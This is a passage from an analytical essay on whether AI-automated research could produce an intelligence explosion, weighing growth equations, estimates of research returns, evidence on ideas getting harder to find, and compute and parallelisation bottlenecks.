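But whether the improvements are linear depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about ten each time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to show that the same progress can be linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. So we can't tell how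 fast intelligence has grown from either Bostrom's millions or Thorstad's straight lines. A better argument would measure how much research the machines can do instead of how intelligent they are.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe feedback of this kind with the equation

*dA/dt = kA^p*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *dA/dt* is how fast it is rising, *k* is a constant that sets the pace, and *p* is the growth exponent, which measures how strongly the present level of technology affects the speed of further progress. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, which keeps the percentage growth rate constant. If *p* is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so the percentage growth rate falls. If *p* is above 1, the speed more than doubles, so the percentage growth rate rises.

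The table shows how long *A* takes to reach various levels if *A* and *k* both start at 1. The unit of time could be a year or a month, depending on the technology.

| Growth exponent *p* | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 4 | Time to reach 8 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 3.66 | never |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | never |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.00 |

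The three cases look similar at first. The first doubling takes between 0.59 and 0.83 units of time, a difference that would be hard to notice in real data. But when *p* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before, and when *p* is 1.5, each takes about 29 per cent less time. When *p* is 1.5, reaching level *A* takes 2 × (1 − 1/√*A*) units of time. As *A* increases, 1/√*A* shrinks towards zero, so *A* becomes infinite after 2 units of time.

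Technology can still improve greatly when growth fades in this sense. With *p* at 0.5, technology reaches 121 times its starting level after 20 units of time, although its growth rate falls from 100 per cent per unit to 9 per cent. Under exponential growth, it would have reached 485 million times its starting level.

Once the machine does all its own design work, Bostrom's assumptions give a growth exponent of 2, because effort is proportional to *A* and the effort needed for each unit of progress is proportional to 1/*A*. Chalmers's premise gives an exponent of 1 if every generation takes the same time.

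An exponent slightly above or below 1 makes less difference than the sharp boundary suggests. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, takes ten years at an exponent of 1, about seven and a half at 1.1 and about fourteen at 0.9. The curve for 1.1 does reach infinity, but only after about fifteen years, and other limits might well have taken effect by then.

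### The condition for acceleration

The growth exponent isn't something anyone can look up, but an equation from the economist Charles Jones, published in 1995, breaks it down into parts that researchers can try to estimate. Leaving out a constant, it is

*dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)*

*L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to *L*. It is at most 1, and is lower when researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

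Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *L^λ* / *A^β*. With a fixed number of human researchers, the numerator stays constant while the denominator grows, so growth slows. People have avoided this slowdown mainly by hiring ever more researchers.

AI changes the top of the fraction. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that *A* measures how much research work they get out of each unit of computing power. With computing power *C*, the amount of research labour is then *L = CA*. Better technology supplies more researchers without anyone hiring them or building more chips. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

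*dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)*

This is the growth equation again, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. If computing power stays fixed, growth speeds up when λ is greater than β, that is, when λ/β is greater than 1. That ratio is the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent.

For example, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, so that the return to research is 1.5. When *A* doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52 after allowing for duplication. But ideas have also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by about 1.32. The growth rate therefore rises by 15 per cent with every doubling of *A*. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, it falls by 13 per cent with every doubling. The growth exponents in the two cases are 1.2 and 0.8. The growth exponent differs from the return to research, but one is above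 1 exactly when the other is.

This is the basis of the best reply to Thorstad. A commenter on *Summary* put it most clearly, writing that AI's research output could grow faster than the difficulty of further improvement, so progress would accelerate even though each doubling was harder than the last. The equation already includes diminishing returns, as β. Showing that ideas get harder to find refutes an intelligence explosion only if they get harder fast enough to outweigh the extra research labour.

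The commenter also argued that the result need not be a mind orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, since orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would have many of the same practical effects. This version is easier to defend because it does not require a scale for measuring intelligence, and a large supply of competent researchers is easier to understand than a vastly superior mind. The commenter's appeal to the hyperbolic curve of past economic growth is less convincing, since growth has fallen short of that curve in recent decades.

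Thorstad knows that many models of an explosion include diminishing returns, but he wants a reason to believe that research labour will keep growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty through many rounds of improvement. The equation cannot provide one because it assumes that λ and β stay constant. Published central estimates of the return to research for software run from about 0.8 to 4, and even a value well above 1 today could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

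So the objection has shifted the burden of proof but hasn't settled the question. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes large and fast enough to matter for safety.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. He replaces *A^p* with *A* × log *A*, so the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*. It has no upper limit, but it rises too slowly to produce a finite-time singularity.

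If *A* starts at 2, for example, it grows to 4, then 16, then 256, then 65,536, squaring at equal intervals. Mathematicians call this double exponential growth. It soon outpaces any exponential, but *A* would need infinitely many of these intervals, and so infinite time, to reach infinity.

In a plausible case that Ord describes, each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers, *A*, grows, because they learn from one another. If each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of *A*, total output is *A* × log *A*. According to Ord, Kurzweil also preferred this form, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

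Whether a process reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows over the range that matters. With *k* at 1, a growth exponent of 1.001 leads to a finite-time singularity, but only after about 1,000 units of time. After 10 units, *A* has risen from 2 to about 47,000. The *A* × log *A* version does not reach infinity in finite time, but it grows far faster over the same 10 units, from 2 to a number with more than 6,000 digits. Real limits would stop it long before it got that large.

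The result also makes measurements harder to interpret. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after that, and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year. Someone considering only the growth equation would wrongly conclude that it was heading for infinity. Ord concludes that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the curve. A measured exponent above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, though limited.

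### The time round the loop

The equations above also assume that each improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

Suppose each generation takes exactly one year and adds the square of *A*'s current level to *A*. Starting from 1, *A* becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. The continuous version of this rule has a growth exponent of 2 and reaches infinity after one year. The version with yearly steps never reaches infinity, because any finite period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of rules with much larger finite gains.

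To reach infinity in a finite time, the generations must shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Generations that last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years. But if they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even though the generation time still approaches zero. When the generations shrink fast enough, adding just 1 to *A* each time is enough to reach infinity. Solomonoff's speed explosion works because each doubling of speed halves the time until the next.

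Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades, while developing a better method for the main stage of a model's training might take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if nothing else changes. His view seems right, because each cycle of improvement takes at least as long as its slowest essential step, and some essential steps involve building or running physical things.

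However, progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time. Suppose that each generation of AI is 50 per cent better than the last, that the first takes a year to build, and that each takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum, *A* reaches infinity after five years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. After about four years and eight months, *A* has risen 130-fold and the generation time has reached its minimum. From then on, *A* grows exponentially at 50 per cent a month, so it rises another 130-fold in the following year.

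Ord expects an explosion to go through roughly three stages. Growth speeds up while AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, then settles into a new exponential at machine speed, and finally flattens as it approaches some ceiling. That ceiling might be the best possible design for a silicon chip or a lack of training data in some fields, and it may be far below the limits of intelligence itself. He also points out that AI could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

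### Making AI cheaper and making it more capable

The derivation of the λ/β condition depends on setting *L = CA*, where *A* is the research labour that a given amount of computing power supplies, so it measures efficiency. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but none of them can do anything new. Ord therefore says that the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that an actual intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model.

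Ord regards the efficiency version as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. This is reasonable once AI can do every part of AI research as well as people can. Until then, the model's estimates may be too high, since it treats extra copies of a system as a substitute for abilities the system lacks. Ord himself doubts that unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

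Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he models research as many different tasks that all have to be done. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and people have to do the rest. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power produces on the tasks that AI can already do.

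Tadepalli's definitions differ slightly from everyday usage. He counts a gain in capability only when a model can do a new task. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable, but Tadepalli calls it more efficient, because it could already do the task.

Suppose first that AI becomes ever cheaper to run but never learns to do new tasks. The tasks left to people then limit research output. The limit depends on how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another, which Tadepalli measures with an elasticity of 0.61. At that value, AI that can do half of the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If it could do 90 per cent of them, the maximum would be about 370-fold. Raising the maximum further would require AI that can do more of the tasks, because greater efficiency would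 not change it.

If AI learns to do more and more tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work, leaving less AI labour for each. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 1,000 more, its total output can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI can do. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would eventually offset this one-off gain.

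A self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no extra staff or chips, therefore needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli derives a condition for each. Whenever the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the ceiling set by the human tasks. The efficiency condition is the same λ/β condition as before. Models that begin with fully automated research leave out the capability condition, which is new.

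He tests whether recent progress meets the conditions by comparing how fast AI has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The computing power needed for a given result has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. This gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold of 1. His figure for capability is 3.45, which he derives from METR's time horizons by assuming that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. This figure is probably too high, because METR's tasks are much tidier than most research.

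Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only how much the published evidence varies. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases, so it is the more likely obstacle. The estimates he combines for how fast efficiency is improving range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. This rate accounts for more of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold than all his other inputs together. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who also separate efficiency from capability, focus on measuring the elasticities directly.

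In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration always ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord's work on generation times is a good reason not to take the singularity literally, since the model has no minimum time for a round of improvement. With a return of 1.07, the acceleration would also be very hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth. Because λ cannot be greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency would eventually take at most about 4 per cent less time than the one before.

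Tadepalli's model also leaves out two things that could matter more than the exact value of the return. It includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power needed for their experiments, which could slow progress. It also always leaves some tasks to people, so it cannot describe what would happen if AI took over all AI research.

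## Whether ideas get harder to find

Every version of the condition for acceleration depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard evidence that they do. It is also the source of the eighteen-fold figure for chips that Thorstad used against Bostrom.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If 1,000 researchers keep a technology improving by 4 per cent a year, and the same 4 per cent later takes 2,000 researchers, research productivity has halved. Growth can therefore stay steady for decades while research productivity falls, as long as the number of researchers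 rises fast enough to offset the fall.

The number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density under Moore's law rose eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, or about 7 per cent a year. Research productivity halved roughly every ten years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) reports declines in research productivity "everywhere we look", including in work on crop yields and life expectancy and in the US economy as a whole.

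The definition is demanding because research productivity stays constant only if the same team keeps adding the same percentage. If a team adds 100 units a year to a technology that stands at 1,000, the technology grows by 10 per cent. Once it reaches 2,000, the same 100 units add only 5 per cent, so the team counts as half as productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

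The chip figures give a rough estimate of λ/β, the return to research, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. In Jones's equation, growth stays steady only if *L^λ* rises as fast as *A^β*. Over a long period of steady growth, λ/β therefore equals the number of times technology doubles divided by the number of times research effort doubles. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, so the return was about 5.

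Chip density, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, is far above the threshold of 1. Progress would have accelerated if each doubling of chip density had also doubled the supply of chip researchers, but it didn't accelerate because chips could not do the research.

The same calculation for the whole economy gives a very different return, of about 0.7. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, show that US research spending has roughly tripled since 1977 while productivity growth has stayed about flat. At the long-run US growth rate of about 2 per cent a year, output rises 2.2-fold in forty years. The true return is probably lower, since some of that growth had nothing to do with research.

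### What patents add

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure growth and assume it tracks ideas one for one. Fort and colleagues object that if regulation or a lack of competition holds growth back, the calculation shows a fall in research productivity even though researchers are finding as many ideas as ever. They also point out that the equation can fit any data if β is free to differ between industries and periods.

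They therefore study the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth. They use patents as their measure of ideas and match US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021. This lets them test four possible meanings of "harder to find".

| Possible meaning | What happened in US firms |
|---|---|
| Firms get fewer patents per research dollar | Patents per dollar rose between 1977 and 2017 |
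| An extra research dollar yields less | The elasticity of patents with respect to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Patenting is falling in all firms, whatever they spend | Only 2 of 18 tests found a significant steady decline |
| Patents contribute less to a firm's growth | The link did not weaken, and was strongest in later years |

An elasticity of 0.26 means a firm got about 20 per cent more patents when it doubled its research spending, and an elasticity of 0.48 means it got about 39 per cent more. These are correlations within firms, so they do not prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents.

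Earlier studies found that patents per research dollar were falling. Fort and colleagues find the same decline among publicly traded firms, but not across firms as a whole. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, identified by how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, fell from 73 to 12 per cent. Studies that focus on manufacturers or public companies therefore miss a growing share of American invention.

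The part of growth that a firm's own patents do not explain did decline, particularly after 2002. One possible cause is that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists others, including slower growth in the labour supply and large firms that use state power to protect themselves. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might have become harder to sell.

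The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose that 1,000 researchers produce 100 new ideas a year when the stock of ideas is 1,000, and 150 a year when it is 3,000. New ideas per researcher rise by half, but the stock's annual growth rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it halves. In Jones's equation, rising output per researcher implies that β is below 1, and falling growth per researcher implies that it is above 0. These findings are compatible, but they don't establish whether λ is greater than β.

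Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms keep many inventions secret and a patent may be worth millions or nothing. The study checks for quality with citations and breakthroughs, which helps, but it cannot count unpatented ideas. It also gives little reason to doubt the chip result, because chip density measures the technology directly.

The 2026 study makes the economy-wide return of 0.7 a poor guide to AI research. Growth may be falling short after ideas are found, and an AI company can use a better training method without waiting for other firms to adopt it. This slightly strengthens the case for an intelligence explosion but weakens the case for explosive economic growth, which depends on ideas spreading through the economy.

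### Estimates for software

The most relevant estimates are for AI software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, through better algorithms, training methods and data alone. They collected measurements of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls. It halved about every 15 or 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, every four months in Go, and every 25 days in the video game Dota. The figures for translation and games cover shorter periods and are rougher.

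Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. An informal estimate found that the cost of running a model halved every 3.6 months, but that includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running models. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which would put the return above 1.

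The table shows how much depends on the doubling time. It assumes that research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses for staff growth at leading laboratories.

| Doubling time of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (running costs) | 10-fold | 2.6 |
| 5 months (fast end of Epoch's range) | 5.3-fold | 1.9 |
| 6 months (Eth and Davidson) | 4-fold | 1.6 |
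| 8 months (Epoch's central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 1.2 |
| 14 months (slow end of Epoch's range) | 1.8-fold | 0.7 |

The return falls to exactly 1 at a doubling time of nine and a half months, well inside Epoch's range. So the best available data on language models point towards acceleration but don't rule out fading. The published central estimates for different kinds of software vary just as widely.

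In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite both Eth and Davidson and a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho as evidence that software progress does not accelerate by itself without additional feedback loops. This does not contradict the point above, because they are discussing research done by a fixed number of people. Progress then accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. β is not negative in software, agriculture or semiconductors. The condition for AI researchers is much less strict, since λ only has to exceed β.

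There are good reasons to think any single estimate of the return could be too low or too high. If laboratories have only recently sped up their hiring, efficiency may still be catching up, and the ratio of growth rates is too low. The ratio may also be too low because it leaves out new abilities, which Forethought thinks may matter more than efficiency. But laboratories have also used far more computing power for experiments, and if that explains part of the gain in efficiency, the return to researchers alone is lower than the figures in the table.

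AI's progress so far may also have been unusually fast. A study of algorithms in general, which Forethought uses as a check, found that close to half of the families it examined had barely become more efficient over several decades. About a quarter had doubled their efficiency repeatedly, taking less than a year on average each time. AI software has been in the fast group so far, but it may not stay there.

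### The rising price of progress

According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted in 2026 that AI progress had accelerated but showed that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Ramez Naam is also sceptical, and calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

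Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a capability index rises by the same number of points every year, each point costs 3.5 times as much as it did a year earlier and about 500 times as much as five years earlier.

However, it is hard to know what a "unit of progress" is worth, as with Elo ratings in chess. If each point on an index multiplies the amount of useful work a model can do, further points could still be worth pursuing even if each takes more resources than the last.

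Training costs can also rise without ideas getting harder to find. A company that buys 3.5 times as much computing power for its next model spends more money, even if its researchers find new ideas as easily as before. Evidence that ideas in AI research were getting harder to find wouldn't settle whether an intelligence explosion could happen either, since Eth and Davidson already assume that they are.

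The cost argument is stronger against people who extrapolate the recent trend. Part of that trend comes from growth in spending, which cannot continue at 3.5-fold a year for long. When that growth slows, progress will slow too, unless automated research makes up the difference.

### Evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an earlier reply to the claim that returns must diminish sharply. He asked how much additional thinking ability an investment in a larger, faster or better-designed brain produces. Human evolution was one of his main pieces of evidence.

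Yudkowsky concluded from the evolution of the brain that returns to improving it need not fall steeply, at least over the range that human evolution covered. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees several million years ago, and our brains are now roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Natural selection did not become any better at designing brains in that time. If each improvement had required many times more selection than the one before, progress should have slowed almost to a halt. Larger brains also use a lot of energy, so they would have stopped spreading if they no longer brought enough benefit. Instead, brains kept growing for much of that period, and the gains were enough to take our species from stone tools to computers.

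This is decent evidence against the idea that intelligence becomes very hard to increase just above the level of an ape. It is much weaker evidence about machines far above the human level, because it covers only a threefold increase in brain size. Language and knowledge that builds up over generations also explain part of the difference between people and chimpanzees. And the benefit of a slightly larger brain to a hunter is a different quantity from the difficulty of the next discovery in AI. The argument makes a low return to research less certain, but it cannot supply a value for λ or β.

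### Researchers that can be copied

The more direct reply to Bloom and colleagues is that AI could increase the supply of researchers faster than hiring does. The chip industry needed four decades of hiring to increase its research effort eighteen-fold. A company with an AI system that can do research could run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

Prices give an idea of how quickly the number of copies could grow. Epoch found, according to Hindustan Times, that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 18 times as much after 14 months. But the decline slows from about 66 per cent a quarter for a new capability to 32 per cent after two years. Competition between sellers also causes some of the fall in price, so the fall overstates how quickly research makes AI more efficient.

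Each copy might also do more than a person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, says current AI systems work about ten times as fast as people. Since they could also work through nights and weekends, he expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much in a week as a human one. He adds that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where AI systems have improved very quickly because they can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers can be checked.

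*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, suggests that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts broader but slower acceleration, with a century of technological progress in a decade.

The research workforce would be less powerful than these numbers suggest, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.4, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about sixfold. If the return to research is below 1, a single increase in the workforce, however large, does not make progress accelerate indefinitely.

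It could still have a very large effect. Suppose that software efficiency has been doubling every six months when automation suddenly multiplies the research workforce by 100. Let λ be 0.4 and β be 0.6, so the return is only two-thirds and growth eventually fades. Efficiency at first doubles about once a month. The growth rate then falls by 13 per cent with each doubling, returning to its original level only when efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. This takes about three years, compared with almost seven at the old pace.

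So even if ideas get harder to find too quickly for an intelligence explosion, automated research is still likely to have significant effects. But the example assumes that software can improve 10,000-fold, and that 100 times as many researchers can make progress without 100 times as many chips for their experiments.

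## Compute, experiments and other bottlenecks

An AI company needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but those researchers then compete for chips whenever they want to train a test model. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

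Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Cooks and ovens are complements, because extra cooks are little help in a kitchen with one oven. Research labour would be a substitute for computing power if AI researchers could reason their way to a better training method and confirm it with a few small tests. It would be a complement if every promising idea needed a large training run.

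Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

*F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

*F* is total research effort, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The exponent ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of chips to staff when their relative price changes by one per cent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

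The table shows how research effort changes as the number of researchers rises and the number of chips stays fixed, assuming γ is one half and everything starts at 1. The last column gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when *F* replaces *L* in Jones's equation.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers | Condition for acceleration |
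|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | λ/β above 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | λ/β above 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | β below 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | β below 0 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort. Progress then keeps accelerating only if β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion.

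The ceiling need not be low, however. If the weight on computing power were 0.01 instead of 0.5, an elasticity of 0.5 would still allow a hundredfold rise in research effort. A company could have a dramatic burst of progress before it noticed the shortage of chips.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. They measured how much more computing power per employee the companies used as a result.

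The first version of the model treats raw computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 2.58, which suggests that the two are strong substitutes. When staff became twice as expensive relative to computing power, companies used about six times as much computing power per employee.

The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The reasoning is that a method that works well in a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments get bigger as models do. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

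Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, and both answers follow from that fact. If the input is raw computing power, its price was falling, so companies were shifting their spending towards the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. If the input is a near-frontier experiment, its price was rising faster than wages because the models were growing so quickly. Companies were then spending a larger share on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

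Whitfill and Wu could not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, the estimate should not have changed when they accounted for the size of the largest models, and it changed completely. The second depends on a guess about how much compute went to research. A press report put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, so part of the very close fit is automatic.

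The rest of the data is also rough. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The second version seems closer to how laboratories work, but its estimate is less trustworthy than the first. Both estimates also describe how companies responded to price changes over years, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if the research workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold.

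In separate work, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider the intermediate case, an elasticity of 1. They estimate that leading laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. Labour then has a weight of only one third, so the return to research must be above 3 for progress to keep accelerating. The software doubling times discussed earlier implied returns between 0.7 and 2.6, which would all be too low.

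Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further statistics of this kind. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. If a team with a tenth of the chips did almost as well, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than many people fear. They also propose testing whether algorithms that perform best in small training runs also do so in large ones, and measuring how much of the recent progress came from better data instead of better algorithms.

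Only a few companies can afford to test whether an improvement still works at the largest scale, because the test requires a training run of that size. Those companies may already know part of the answer from their own failed experiments.

### Smaller tests, better guesses and more chips

Forethought says the two main obstacles to a software explosion are the limited number of experiments and the time needed to train each new model. People who still expect an explosion usually reply that researchers can learn more from the chips they have.

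One way around limited compute is to run smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-scale results, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this is a one-time gain and does not affect whether progress keeps accelerating. For the gains to continue, AI systems would have to get steadily better at predicting full-scale results from small tests. That is possible, since a more intelligent researcher should be better at prediction, but nobody has shown that it would happen fast enough.

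Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, a researcher who always knew which one to run would get twenty times as many improvements from the same chips. Selection alone cannot do better than that, although a better researcher might also think of experiments that lead to larger improvements.

Some evidence supports each side. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which faster growth in training compute did not explain. But Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI's use of AI-generated text per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of chips for experiments would produce roughly this pattern, but we would also see it if much of the extra text had little to do with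 experiments.

The last reply is that the stock of chips can grow. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, compared with about 2.3-fold for its staff. In the formula above, ten times as many researchers with ten times as many chips produce ten times the effort, whatever the elasticity. AI could help supply the chips by improving their design and running the factories.

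This reply works better against the claim that progress must stop than the claim that it must slow down. If chips are the bottleneck, research can't go faster than the chip supply allows, and new factories take years to build. More chips may not even allow more useful experiments. If a company uses its new chips to train models ten times larger, and a useful experiment also has to be ten times larger, the company can't run any more useful experiments than before.

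### Many agents in parallel

Even unlimited chips would not let a company do all its research at once, because some steps depend on the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* still treats an explosion as the probable result of automated research. But its argument implies that forecasting the timing also requires estimating how quickly technology improves our ability to do large amounts of research in parallel.

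Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, looks at experiments with groups of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He distinguishes a group's speed from its "intelligence", meaning its ability to solve harder problems. He accepts that more agents make many jobs faster, but finds that the gains on harder problems are logarithmic at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same amount. In some experiments, the gains flatten out even sooner.

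Models of an intelligence explosion assume much more. In the illustrative version of Eth and Davidson's model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4, well above the usual maximum of 1.

His charts compare these assumptions with the experiments at 100 agents and at a billion. The unit is the gain from using ten agents instead of one. The next table uses the same unit for four simple curves.

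| How results rise with the number of agents | Gain with 100 agents | Gain with a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 11 | 111 million |
| As the power 0.6 | 5.0 | 84,000 |
| As the power 0.1 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Logarithmically | 2 | 9 |

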